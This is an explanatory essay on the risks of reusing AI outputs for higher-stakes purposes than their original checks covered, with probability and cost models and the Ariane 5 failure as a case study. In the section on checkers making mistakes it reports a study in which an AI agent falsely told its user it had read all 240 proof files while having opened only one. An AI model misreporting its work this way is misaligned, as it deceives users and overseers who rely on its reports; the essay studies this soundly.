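# Reusing AI outputs for higher stakes than they were checked for

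## Why a check made for one use does not cover another

People keep much of what AI systems produce for them. A program meant for one afternoon stays in a shared folder, and months later someone uses it for a purpose its first user never had in mind. Any earlier checking usually suited the first use. When an error would do more damage in the later use, someone has to decide how much of that checking still counts.

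In an invented case, an analyst at a retailer asks a language model for a script to clean a test file of 200 made-up customers, which has untidy dates and some repeated rows. She runs the script, scrolls through the result, and sees tidy dates and no repeats. A year later, a colleague finds the script and sets it to run every night on the live customer table, which holds four million records. He doesn't read the code because, as far as he knows, it has always worked.

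The script is an *output*, which is anything an AI system produced that people can keep and reuse, whether code, text, data, a proof or an analysis. The *stakes* are the loss that follows if the output is wrong in a given use. That loss was a few minutes of annoyance for the test file, but for the customer table it includes lost orders and letters to the wrong people. A *check*, or verification, is work done to find out whether an output is good enough for a stated use. The analyst's glance was a reasonable check for her purpose. An output's *cleared use* is the use, with its limits, for which it has passed a check. The script's cleared use was tidying one file of invented people while the analyst watched. The colleague's reuse of the unchanged script was a *promotion*, which means moving an output into a use with higher stakes than its cleared use.

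Soon the billing department sends invoices from the cleaned table. In *Managing Verification Debt*, a commentary on research with AI, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) argue that trouble starts at this kind of step. They consider an unchecked idea harmless as long as everyone can see that it is provisional, but a liability builds up once a later claim or decision relies on it. *Verification debt* is the checking that still needs to be done on any kind of output that later work already relies on. The term does not imply that the output is wrong. The script may be perfectly good, but nobody has reason to think it will work for four million real customers.

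### How the old check falls short

**The same error can do more harm in a new use.** Suppose the script misreads one date in 10,000 and each row has one date. The test file had about a 2% chance of containing a misread date, and the result would have been one wrong row about a fictional person. At the same rate, the live table would have about 400 wrong records. The analyst was unlikely to catch such an error at a glance, and for her purpose she did not need to.

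Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, discusses Richard Rudner's argument that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a sample of ball bearings for roller skates and a sample of polio vaccine both pass their tests, and the results make it equally probable that each whole lot is good. It can be right to accept the bearings and reject the vaccine, because a bad lot of vaccine would do more harm.

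Jeffrey then pointed out that calling a lot of vaccine free from active virus leaves open who will receive it. The evidence might be sufficient for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. Nobody can judge how bad it would be to wrongly "accept" the statement until they know which action will follow. Rudner had concluded that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, whereas Jeffrey concluded that they should report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses. On either view, a verdict of "good enough" is incomplete until somebody names the use. A note on the analyst's script reading "checked, fine" would have the same defect. The acceptance threshold, the lowest probability of soundness at which using an output is worth the risk, rises with the stakes, so a script that met it for one use can fall short for another even if nobody has found anything wrong.

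**The new use raises questions that the check did not cover.** The analyst wanted to know whether the dates looked right. Her colleague needs to know whether the script finishes before morning, whether it copies names and addresses into an unprotected log, and how it handles two different customers who share a name and a birthday. The test file contained no such pair. Checking the dates more thoroughly would not answer any of his questions.

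*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, divides every check into a claim (what somebody asserts), an artefact (what somebody actually runs) and a verdict (what the tool reports). A good tool gives a dependable verdict on the artefact, but it does not establish that the artefact matches the claim. If they do not match, "the verdict is still correct, but about something else". Reusing an output for higher stakes creates this mismatch even where there was none before. The claim grows, for example, from "tidies this file" to "is safe to run on the customer table", while the only test anyone has run is the old one.

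*Lost in Code Generation* (Cito and Bork, 2025) recounts how Leonel Acevedo, who is not a programmer, used AI coding assistants to build an online subscription service that won paying customers. As their number grew, the application slowed and became brittle under load. Then attackers bypassed the subscription checks, ran up usage on exposed access keys and wrote junk into the database. A demonstration in which one honest user signs up and pays would not have revealed either problem. Cito and Bork offer the story as an illustration, not as evidence of how often this happens.

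*Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Jahan, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh, and 89.8% said that they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. The most common method was reading the code (78.1%), and fewer than half ran automated tests (46.0%). Of the 20 people interviewed afterwards, 14 described testing the generated code, but only four described examining edge cases, the unusual inputs on which programs tend to break. The results suggest that developers more often check too narrowly than not at all, though the answers are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and the study did not measure whether the checking worked.

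**The surroundings have changed.** An output can also fail when the purpose and the questions have stayed much the same. If the retailer has since opened an American branch, its forms put the month before the day, but the script still reads 03/04 as the third of April. Reading the day first was correct for every row of the test file, but it is wrong for the new customers. The differences can be mundane. One tester told Jahan and colleagues about an AI-assisted program that became "a bit slow" when it moved from a training server to the production server.

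### Ariane 5 flight 501

The best-documented case of this kind did not involve AI. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software was practically the same as the software used in that unit on the older Ariane 4.

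One function in that software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the launch team could restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The programme kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed this was because people saw no sense in changing software that had worked, which is a reasonable motive, since every change can introduce a new fault.

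The function computed a value that grew with the rocket's horizontal velocity, then converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. The engineers had identified seven variables at risk in such operations and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because a target for the computer's workload limited how much protection they could add, and because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The margin existed on Ariane 4's trajectory, although nobody had fully analysed how the value might change after lift-off, but on Ariane 5 horizontal velocity built up five times faster.

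About 30 seconds into the flight, the value passed the limit. The backup unit shut down, as its specification required after any software error. The active unit shut down within a tenth of a second, because both ran the same code on the same flight. The active unit was now sending diagnostic data. The main computer treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

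Tests exposed the unit to environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5. But the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so no test used it. Simulations of the complete flight used a software stand-in for the unit, partly because the real one was already considered fully qualified. The board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that qualification alone, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated such equipment. It found that a ground test feeding the unit simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault.

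The board also criticised the documentation. The source code did not give the reasons for leaving three variables unprotected, and the volume of project paperwork hid them from outside reviewers. Nor did the unit's specification state the operating restrictions that followed from the way the engineers had built it. The software had been cleared for flight on a trajectory like Ariane 4's, but no document stated that limit. The board judged that stating it would have revealed the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory. The European Space Agency's correction plan, set out in *Ariane 501* (1996), included running real trajectories on the unit's electronics. That test was neither new nor difficult, but someone had to notice that a different rocket called for it.

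### What AI changes

Jeffrey's vaccine example is seventy years old, and managers were mistaking prototypes for products long before language models existed. AI makes this kind of reuse more common and leaves fewer of the old warning signs.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labour and expertise needed to produce a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter against unreliable ones. AI has reduced the work of producing such a paper without reducing the work of checking it to a comparable degree. A community can keep up only while the total effort needed to check every item stays within the effort it has available. One developer interviewed by Jahan and colleagues fell behind on his own. He generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days, and after two weeks of reviewing had still not opened every file. In mathematics,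 Celik and Al-Hashimi note that OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated manuscripts while mathematicians were still working through a long one from the month before, and that some entries were later revised or withdrawn.

Ma doubts that better AI checkers will close the gap, because a better generator lets one person produce many more items with little extra effort, while every item still needs its own check. This is reasoning rather than measurement, and Celik and Al-Hashimi acknowledge that more capable models can help with verification. They add that an output's length is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check, since a brief answer may contain one assumption that takes days to investigate.

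AI output also looks finished whether it is good or bad. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints posted up to June 2024 and used a statistical detector to identify those probably written with a language model's help. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among the unassisted papers, but a worse chance among the assisted ones. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. They applied the detector only to abstracts, the models of that period were weaker than today's, and the study's design cannot establish cause. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) gives a plausible explanation: the roughness of a draft used to hint at the effort behind it, and that hint is lost when every manuscript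 reads smoothly.

This doesn't mean that AI-assisted work is poor. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), an analysis of 69,209 articles in health informatics, found that assisted papers had visibility and impact similar to those of the control groups. Assisted papers can be as good on average as others even if their polish no longer helps a reader tell the good ones from the bad. A finished look is therefore no reason to check an output less before reusing it. Generated software can seem even more finished, as Cito and Bork point out, because the prototype really does run.

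Often, too, there is no author who remembers the shortcuts. Engineers who built prototypes by hand generally knew that they had put off validating the data or securing the system, and could warn whoever wanted to deploy the prototype. Cito and Bork argue that many people who now build with AI never had that knowledge. Professionals lose it as well. Of the 20 people Jahan and colleagues interviewed, 16 reported difficulty recovering the rationale behind AI-generated code, and seven of those attributed it to missing comments or documentation. On Ariane, the reasoning was hard to find, but people had done it and agreed on it. The retailer's analyst never decided that the day comes before the month, so she could not have told her colleague about that limit of the script if he had asked.

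Promotion commonly happens along four routes:

- **Code.** A prototype or a one-off script becomes part of a live service that other people depend on.
- **Training data.** Generated text goes into the material from which developers train another model, and an error in it can resurface in outputs that nobody connects with the original.
- **Cited text.** Somebody copies a generated statement into a document, and later writers cite the document as the source for it.
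- **Research.** A draft finding, analysis or proof becomes the ground for a further study, or for a decision about money, treatment or policy.

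## How much a passed check tells you

Few people check everything in an AI output before they use it. Someone who receives a briefing with 40 factual claims may look up five and, if all five are right, rely on the rest. This is a *partial check*, which examines only some of an output's parts or properties. The *predictive value of a pass* is the probability that an output that passed a partial check is sound. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a formula for this probability, which can also be used to calculate how much checking a riskier use requires.

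### The model

In this model, an output is a list of n claims. A sound output contains no false claims, and a bad one contains f of them, where "false" includes claims that the evidence doesn't support. The prior, p, is the probability that the output is sound before anyone checks it. A checker picks b claims at random, judges each one correctly, and passes the output if all b are true.

A sound output always passes. A bad output passes only if the sample misses every false claim. There are C(n, b) ways to choose b claims out of n, and C(n − f, b) of those choices avoid the false ones, so the chance that a bad output passes is

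q = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b)

The outputs that pass are the sound ones, which make up a share p of all outputs, plus the bad ones that slipped through, which make up (1 − p) × q. The predictive value of a pass is the sound part of that mixture:

predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

Suppose the retailer's analyst asks a language model for a briefing on a possible supplier. The briefing makes 40 claims. She thinks it is equally likely to be sound or bad, and a bad one would have two false claims. She checks five claims at random. The chance that her sample misses the first false claim is 35/40, and the chance that it then misses the second is 34/39, so a bad briefing passes with probability 0.763, or about three times in four. If all five claims are correct, the predictive value is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.763), or 0.567, which is less than seven percentage points above her initial confidence.

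Whether a predictive value of 0.567 is enough depends on the stakes. Let V be the gain from using a sound output and L the loss from using a bad one. Using an output that passed is worthwhile on average if the predictive value times V is at least (1 − predictive value) times L. This holds when the predictive value is at least L/(V + L), the *acceptance threshold*.

If the analyst only wants background for a first phone call, the loss from a bad briefing might be about equal to the gain from a good one. With L = V the threshold is 0.5, which the briefing clears after five checks but would have just met with none. Later the purchasing department wants to sign a contract based on the same briefing. Now L = 10V, so the threshold rises to 10/11, or 0.909, and using the briefing after five checks would lose 3.8V on average. To reach 0.909, the analyst needs to check a total of 27 of the 40 claims.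 The probability that both false claims are among the 13 unchecked ones is then 13/40 × 12/39, which is exactly 0.1.

The same arithmetic gives the largest loss that each amount of checking can justify:

| Claims checked, of 40 | Chance that a bad output passes | Predictive value of a pass | Largest loss at which use still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.0V |
| 5 | 0.763 | 0.567 | 1.3V |
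| 10 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 1.8V |
| 20 | 0.244 | 0.804 | 4.1V |
| 27 | 0.100 | 0.909 | 10V |
| 36 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 130V |

Later checks justify taking much more risk than earlier ones. If half the claims pass, the output is worth using when the possible loss is up to about four times the gain. If 16 more pass, that limit rises to 130 times the gain. A light check that was sensible for a casual use therefore provides only a small part of the assurance a serious use needs.

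How much of the old check counts towards the 27 depends on what the analyst wrote down. If the record shows which five claims she picked, she can draw 22 more from the other 35. If there is no usable record, she has to check all 27. If a note says only that five random claims passed, without listing them, she still needs to check 26 even if she trusts the note, because the new sample may include the same claims.

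### The two numbers nobody knows

The figure of 27 depends heavily on p and f, which are both guesses. If nine in ten such briefings are sound, three checks are enough for the contract. If two in ten are sound, it takes 34. With the prior back at 0.5, the contract requires 36 checks if a bad briefing contains one false claim, and 14 if it contains five.

Published error rates are one starting point for the prior. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) quotes Vectara's October 2026 leaderboard, which measures how often models add unsupported statements when they summarise a document. The rates for the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Those rates are for summarising, and the analyst's briefing is a different task. Longer outputs are also more likely to contain an error. If each claim had an independent 1% chance of being false, a 40-claim output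 would be free of errors about 67% of the time, and at 5%, about 13% of the time. An organisation that keeps the results of its own full checks has a better basis for p than any leaderboard.

Someone who can't defend a particular prior can still run the calculation with a low one and a high one. If both lead to the same decision, the uncertainty about the prior doesn't matter.

### What the experiments tested

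Bańka and Chudziak tested the formula on outputs they assembled from two public datasets, FEVEROUS and FEVER, whose claims are labeled by whether the evidence supports them. Sound outputs contained only supported claims, while bad ones also included one, two or five false claims. They varied the length from 10 to 80 claims and the number of checks from three to ten, with a prior of 0.5. For every combination they built 1,000 sound and 1,000 bad outputs and simulated 20 random checks on each.

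On FEVEROUS, with five claims checked per output and two false claims in each bad output, the predictive value of a pass fell from 0.820 for outputs of 10 claims to 0.532 for outputs of 80. Bad outputs passed 22% of the time at 10 claims and 88% at 80. The overall pass rate rose from 61% to 94%, so someone watching only the pass rate would have thought quality was improving. Results on FEVER were almost the same, with the predictive value falling from 0.818 to 0.533.

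The predictive value fell because adding true claims around a fixed number of false ones makes a check less likely to hit a false one. More checks help only a little if the output is long. With 80 claims, five of them false, going from three checks to ten raised the predictive value from 0.550 to 0.667. The predictive value fell much less when the number of errors grew with the output. With one claim in five false, it went from 0.819 at 10 claims to 0.761 at 80.

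For two false claims and a prior of 0.5, reaching a predictive value of 0.8 takes five checks in an output of 10 claims and 40 in an output of 80, so the share that must be checked does not fall as outputs get longer. Bańka and Chudziak also give a shortcut for large n, in which the number of checks is about (n/f) × log(1/q₀), where q₀ is the highest tolerable chance of a bad pass. The shortcut is only safe when the sample is a small part of the output. For the supplier contract, it gives 46 checks for a briefing that has only 40 claims.

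The experiments show little more than that the formula was worked out correctly. The labels decided every verdict and the computer picked claims at random, so the results could hardly differ from the formula, whatever the claims were about. Real claims are harder to judge. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), the paper that introduced the dataset, the main difficulty was reasoning over several pieces of evidence for about 16% of claims, combining tables with text for 14%, and working with numbers for 10%. None of these difficulties affected the simulated checker. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they did not study real AI-written documents or human or automatic fact-checkers, and that in real outputs claims may differ in importance and errors may be correlated.

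### When the checker makes mistakes

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) measured how often an automatic checker misses errors. One model answered 160 questions about European heart guidelines from memory, and a smaller model compared each claim in the answers with passages from the guidelines. The researchers audited every claim the checker had refuted on its first pass, and a physician confirmed 59 distinct false claims. A single run of the checker caught between 35.6% and 41.2% of them, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These rates may overstate how many errors the checker catches, since the audit covered only questions on which it had flagged something.

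Suppose the analyst runs all 40 claims through a checker that catches each false claim with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and never objects to a true one. A briefing with two false claims still passes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the predictive value is 0.735. Under the original model, checking all 40 claims would have raised it to 1.

Checkers also reject true claims. In the cardiology study, only about half of the claims the checker refuted were false, and corrections made in response to the checker introduced 35% of the genuine errors left in the final answers. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells a fact-checking product, tested two commercial checking models on 29,320 claims from a public benchmark. Each accepted about 89% of supported claims and rejected about 67% of unsupported ones. If such a checker's mistakes were independent, a briefing of 40 supported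 claims would get through without an objection less than 1% of the time. People would not keep requiring zero objections for long, and once they start overriding objections, a "pass" no longer means what the formula assumes.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the general form, which replaces the assumption that sound outputs always pass with a measured rate v:

predictive value = p × v / (p × v + (1 − p) × q)

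In its example, 1% of reports are correct before checking, as might be the case for reports of security flaws. If a checker accepts 90% of correct reports and 1% of wrong ones, only 47.6% of the reports it accepts are correct, because there are 99 wrong reports for every correct one.

An AI agent may even misreport how many claims it checked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 5 told its user that it had read all 240 files of mathematical proofs in full, though the log showed that it had opened only one. Three of the proofs had planted defects, and it reported none of them. If each file counts as a claim and the prior probability that the whole set is sound is 0.5, a clean report on all 240 files would establish that the set is sound, while a clean report on one random file gives a predictive value of only 0.503.

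### When errors share a cause

Suppose the bad briefings still average two false claims, but in a group of nine, eight have one each and the ninth has ten because the model misread a column heading. After 27 random checks, the ninth almost never passes, but each of the other eight passes with probability 13/40. The predictive value of a pass drops from 0.909 to 0.776 because many of the errors are now in one briefing, where they are easiest to find, and more briefings have a single error that is hard to find.

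Shared causes do more damage when they affect the checker too. Running a weak checker several times, or running several checkers, and requiring every verdict to agree helps less if some errors are more likely than others to fool the checker. Han (2026) calculates the effect in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the checker accepts 30% of wrong answers on average. After ten passes in a row, the answer would be right 99.9994% of the time if the checker's misses were independent, but 98.2% of the time if two verdicts on the same error had a moderate correlation of 0.3. Later rounds add less and less because the errors that survive the early rounds are the ones this checker tends to miss.

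Repeating the check may also help only up to a point. If one wrong answer in ten is of a kind that the checker never catches, then by Han's formula the probability that a passed answer is right can't exceed 0.909, however many times the checker runs. That would barely be enough for the supplier contract. The result is mathematical, with tests on synthetic data, and assumes that the checker never rejects a right answer.

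Measurements on real models show that their mistakes overlap a lot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, taking the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models made so many of the same mistakes that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The test was hard, because people also disagreed about some of the pairs, and several of the models are now old.

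*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still did better than any single member, whereas in Kohli's study the best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. So a panel can be useful if its members aren't counted as separate pieces of evidence. A checker that works differently, such as a person with the source documents or a program that recomputes the figures, is likely to add more than another prompt to the same model.

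A catch rate can also go out of date as the models writing the outputs improve. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers, and found that stronger writers produced errors that were harder to catch. Weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones carried an early mistake through consistently, so the result looked well reasoned. A checker's catch rate on last year's outputs may therefore overstate its catch rate on this year's.

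### When some claims matter more than others

The formula counts every false claim as equally bad. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives the example of a question about how many planets there are. One answer gives nine, and another gives eight but mixes up the order of Earth and Venus. The two answers get the same score if all claims count equally, though only the first gets the question wrong.

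If the supplier contract depends on three of the 40 claims, say those about the supplier's debts, delivery record and insurance, a random sample of five will include none of them 66% of the time. Checking those three directly is less work and gives the purchasing department more information. Different claims may have mattered for the phone call, so someone has to pick out the important ones again for each use.

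Signs of trouble can also guide which claims to check. Masimov and colleagues had a physician review 100 claims that their checker had accepted, without showing the physician the verdicts. Of the 11 claims that a second, stronger model disputed, 27.3% were wrong, against 2.2% of the randomly chosen claims on which the two models agreed. With only 11 disputed claims, the first figure is very rough, but the gap is wide enough to make such claims a sensible place to start. The simple formula doesn't apply to claims chosen this way. Entering five hand-picked claims as if they were a random five would be misleading, particularly if someone picked the ones that were easiest to look up.

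### When the new use needs a different property

All of this assumes that the new use requires more of what the old check measured. Suppose the retailer wants to publish the supplier briefing, and the worry is that it reveals confidential prices. Every claim in it can be both true and confidential, so a briefing that leaks prices passes a truth check as easily as a safe one. That makes q 1 and leaves the predictive value at the prior, even if all 40 claims are checked for truth instead of five.

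Code can pass a check that it works and still be insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI coding agents on 450 tasks built from real security flaws. The instructions described what the software should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a known attack succeeded. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked on 89.1% of tasks but was both working and secure on 24.7%, so only about 28% of its working programs resisted the attack. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks. The tasks come from places where programmers had already made security mistakes, so these rates don't predict how secure ordinary code would be.

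In one task, the model Kimi-K3 rewrote a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a fault with corrupt archives, and expanded its tests from 27 to 33. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read uploaded files with a setting that lets the uploader decide what kinds of objects the program creates. None of the six extra tests covered this setting. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), an earlier benchmark, found the same pattern with weaker agents. Its best-performing agent's working solutions were insecure 79.3% of the time.

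Formal proof has the same limit, because a proof covers only what someone stated. *VerusEval* (2026) examined AI-written specifications for Verus, a tool that proves that a program meets its specification. Among the specifications that Verus accepted, researchers could prove fewer than half equivalent to the reference version. Accepted specifications were still better on almost every measure, so a pass on one property can be weak evidence about a related one. The strength of that evidence depends on the two properties, and the only way to find out is to test some outputs for both.

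## Deciding whether to check now or at reuse

The calculations so far assumed a known use. But when the analyst first ran her script, nobody knew that a colleague would later run it on the live customer table. She could have tested it thoroughly then, but that would probably have wasted effort on a script she would never open again. Or the retailer could have waited to test it until someone wanted it for something with higher stakes, at the risk that when they did, nobody would mention the testing.

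### Four policies and what they cost

An organisation that keeps many AI outputs can never check them, check them at creation, check them at promotion, or check at both points. The average cost per output depends on these quantities:

- **c** and **c′** are the costs of the early check and the late check.
- **r** is the chance that somebody promotes the output.
- **t** is the chance that somebody notices the promotion in time to check before the new use does any harm.
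- **e** is the chance that the output has a serious defect, meaning one that would cause the loss **L** in the new use.
- **s₀** is the share of serious defects that the early check catches, when the checker doesn't know the later use, and **s** is the share that the late check catches.

If nobody checks, a loss occurs only when someone promotes a defective output, so the average cost is r·e·L. An early check adds c to the cost of every output and misses a share 1 − s₀ of the defects. A late check costs nothing unless someone promotes the output. If the promotion is noticed, the organisation pays c′ for a check that misses a share 1 − s of the defects. If nobody notices, the output goes into its new use unchecked, or with only the early check if the organisation does both.

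never = r·e·L

early = c + r·e·(1 − s₀)·L

late = r·[t·(c′ + e·(1 − s)·L) + (1 − t)·e·L]

both = c + r·[t·(c′ + e·(1 − s)·L) + (1 − t)·e·(1 − s₀)·L]

Suppose, using invented figures, that an early check of a script costs the retailer £40 and a late one £100. One script in 20 gets promoted (r = 0.05), one in ten has a serious defect (e = 0.1), and a serious defect costs £100,000 in the new use. The early check catches half of these defects and the late check catches 80%.

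| Policy | Average cost per output, t = 0.9 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | £500 | £500 | £500 |
| Check at creation | £290 | £290 | £290 |
| Check at promotion | £144.50 | £263 | £381.50 |
| Do both | £159.50 | £203 | £246.50 |

Waiting is cheapest if people notice nine promotions in ten, while doing both checks is cheapest if they notice six in ten. Adding an early check to a late one costs c on every output and helps only when nobody notices a promotion. The early check is worth adding if c is less than r·(1 − t)·e·s₀·L. With these figures, the right-hand side is £250 × (1 − t), which falls below £40 once t exceeds 0.84. A retailer that has never audited what its live systems run has little basis for assuming that t is high.

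The same condition shows which outputs are worth checking early. At t = 0.9, an early check is worthwhile for any script with more than an 8% chance of promotion, and at t = 0.6 the cut-off drops to 2%. A script in a shared folder might well be above the cut-off when one in the analyst's private scratch directory is below it.

### What the model assumes

The formulas leave out repair costs and any harm in the first use. They also assume that the retailer cares only about average cost, that it would use the output whether or not anyone had checked it, and that checks never reject a sound output. Two other assumptions could change the answer.

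The table assumes that the late check finds everything the early check would have found, so the early check has no value once somebody notices the promotion. If the two checks missed defects independently, only 10% of defects would get past both, and doing both would cost £114.50 at t = 0.9 instead of £159.50. Doing both would then cost less than waiting at every value of t. Full independence is unlikely, but an early check that uses a different method from the late one is worth more than the table shows.

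The other is that an early check doesn't affect what people do later. The colleague might see less reason to ask for another look at a script marked "checked". If that lowered t from 0.9 to 0.8, doing both would cost £174 instead of £159.50.

### Losses of very different sizes

The £100,000 is an average, and losses from reuse can differ by factors of thousands. Suppose 90% of promotions put £1,000 at stake, 9% put £100,000 and 1% put £9 million. The average is £99,900, so the table barely changes, but about 90% of that average comes from the 1% of promotions with £9 million at stake. Someone who planned for the typical £1,000 case would never check, because not checking would appear to cost £5 per output, compared with £5.90 for checking at promotion.

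Past records may not correct this mistake, because an organisation that has seen 100 such promotions has a 37% chance of never having seen the £9 million kind. The average in its records would then be around £10,000, a tenth of the true figure.

Noticing the largest promotions matters more than noticing most of them. Suppose people notice 95% of the smaller ones but only half of those with £9 million at stake, perhaps because the largest uses build up gradually through several teams. They would notice almost 95% of promotions overall, well above the 84% cut-off. But the unnoticed ones would cost about £227 per output on average, and an early check that costs £40 and catches half the defects would save £114 of that.

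Unequal losses are also a good reason to wait, because somebody usually knows the stakes by the time of promotion. Suppose a £20,000 check would catch 99% of defects. It would be too expensive to run on every script, but worth running on the one with £9 million at stake, where it cuts the expected loss from £180,000 to £9,000. If the retailer reserves this check for such cases, the average cost of checking at promotion drops from £144 to £76 at t = 0.9.

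### Uses that nobody can undo

People have more time to notice a promotion if they can reverse the use. If the script spoils the customer table and there is a backup, the colleague can restore the table, so a check that comes a few days late still prevents most of the harm. A check that comes after the billing department has sent the invoices is too late to prevent it. If people eventually notice 90% of promotions but only 60% before the invoices go out, t is 0.6 here, and doing both is the cheaper policy.

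An irreversible use also rules out one of the easiest late checks, which is to start small and watch what happens. The retailer can test a cleaning script on a copy of the table for a week, but it can't test a supplier contract this way because the contract is binding once signed.

Some outputs can do harm before they are promoted to higher-stakes use. In *Strategic Technical Debt*, a theoretical paper on shortcuts in early-stage software, Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026) suggest asking whether each shortcut would already have done any harm if the venture died tomorrow. A hardcoded setting only becomes a problem if someone scales up the product, but an unpatched security hole or a missing backup can cause damage while the experiment is still running. Postponing a check for such hazards saves nothing, even if promotion is unlikely.

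### The case for waiting

If few outputs are ever reused, most early checks are wasted. In the retailer's example, a late check costs £100 but is done on only 4.5% of outputs, so the average cost is £4.50 per output. The rest are either never promoted or promoted without anyone noticing. The low rate of reuse is an assumption, which an organisation could test by counting how many of last year's generated scripts anyone still runs.

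Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari treat a shortcut as a financial option. Building the software quickly costs C_s, and building it well costs a larger amount, C_r. If the idea works out, which has probability p, the quick version needs a repair costing D. If it fails, the well-built version has an advantage ΔΠ, the extra value of the parts that the team can carry over to its next idea. With δ as the discount for paying later, the quick version is the better choice if

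C_r − C_s > δ·[p·D + (1 − p)·ΔΠ]

The cost of a later repair should be weighted by the chance that the repair will be needed. In the paper's illustrative calibration of a longer model, a team that gives its product a 30% chance of success should value £1 of promised repair at about 23p. If delay has no running costs, the best time to repair is just before committing to scale up. The ΔΠ term counts against waiting, because careful work can be useful even if the expected use never happens. The same may be true of a check, for example when a function from an abandoned script is reused in another program. The paper contains no empirical results, so it is useful here for its reasoning.

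The checker also knows more at promotion. The analyst would have had to imagine every place her script might be used, whereas her colleague can name the table, the deadline and the departments that rely on the result, so the example gives the late check a catch rate of 80% and the early one 50%.

Checkers may also improve in the meantime. *Variation in Verification* found that stronger models make errors that are harder to catch, but a stored script keeps the errors of the model that wrote it, so a later check can use a newer checker on an older model's work. If waiting a year raised the late catch rate from 80% to 90%, it would save £45 per output at t = 0.9, which is more than the early check costs. However, nobody can count on a gain of that size for a particular kind of output.

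### The case for checking early

Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that sources, assumptions and earlier decisions become harder to reconstruct when evaluation is put off. People forget, and the person who generated an output may have left by the time somebody else wants it. With AI-written code, the team may never have understood it well. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, uses the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before anyone can explain or safely change it. One participant said of later restructuring, "you have no way to begin". Another gave bugs to the AI and then reran the existing tests, which kept the software going without anyone coming to understand it.

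Suppose that in the example, after a year without documentation, the late check catches only 60% of defects. At t = 0.9, the cost of checking only at promotion rises from £144.50 to £234.50. That is still £15 less than doing both checks, because in the model the early check adds nothing once somebody notices the promotion. If the early check also leaves behind an explanation that keeps the late catch rate at 80%, doing both costs £159.50, which is £75 less than checking only at promotion.

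Other work may also come to depend on the output before anyone checks it. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that each dependent step makes an undetected error more consequential. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call a shortcut "contagious" if other components build on it, because the work of repairing it then grows with the product's success, although their formal model leaves this growth out. If three departments already use the cleaned customer table, changing how the script merges customers means changing their reports too. L and the work of repair both grow with the number of dependents, so the case for postponing the check is weak when others build on an output soon after its creation.

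### Do late fixes always cost more?

Many software engineers would choose to check now, following the rule that a defect costs more to fix the later it is found. McConnell (2001) estimated that defects introduced early in a project cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix if they are found late, but acknowledged that the rule had come under attack. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. They had added "often" since the 1987 version of the list because the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and because good architecture could reduce it even in large, critical ones.

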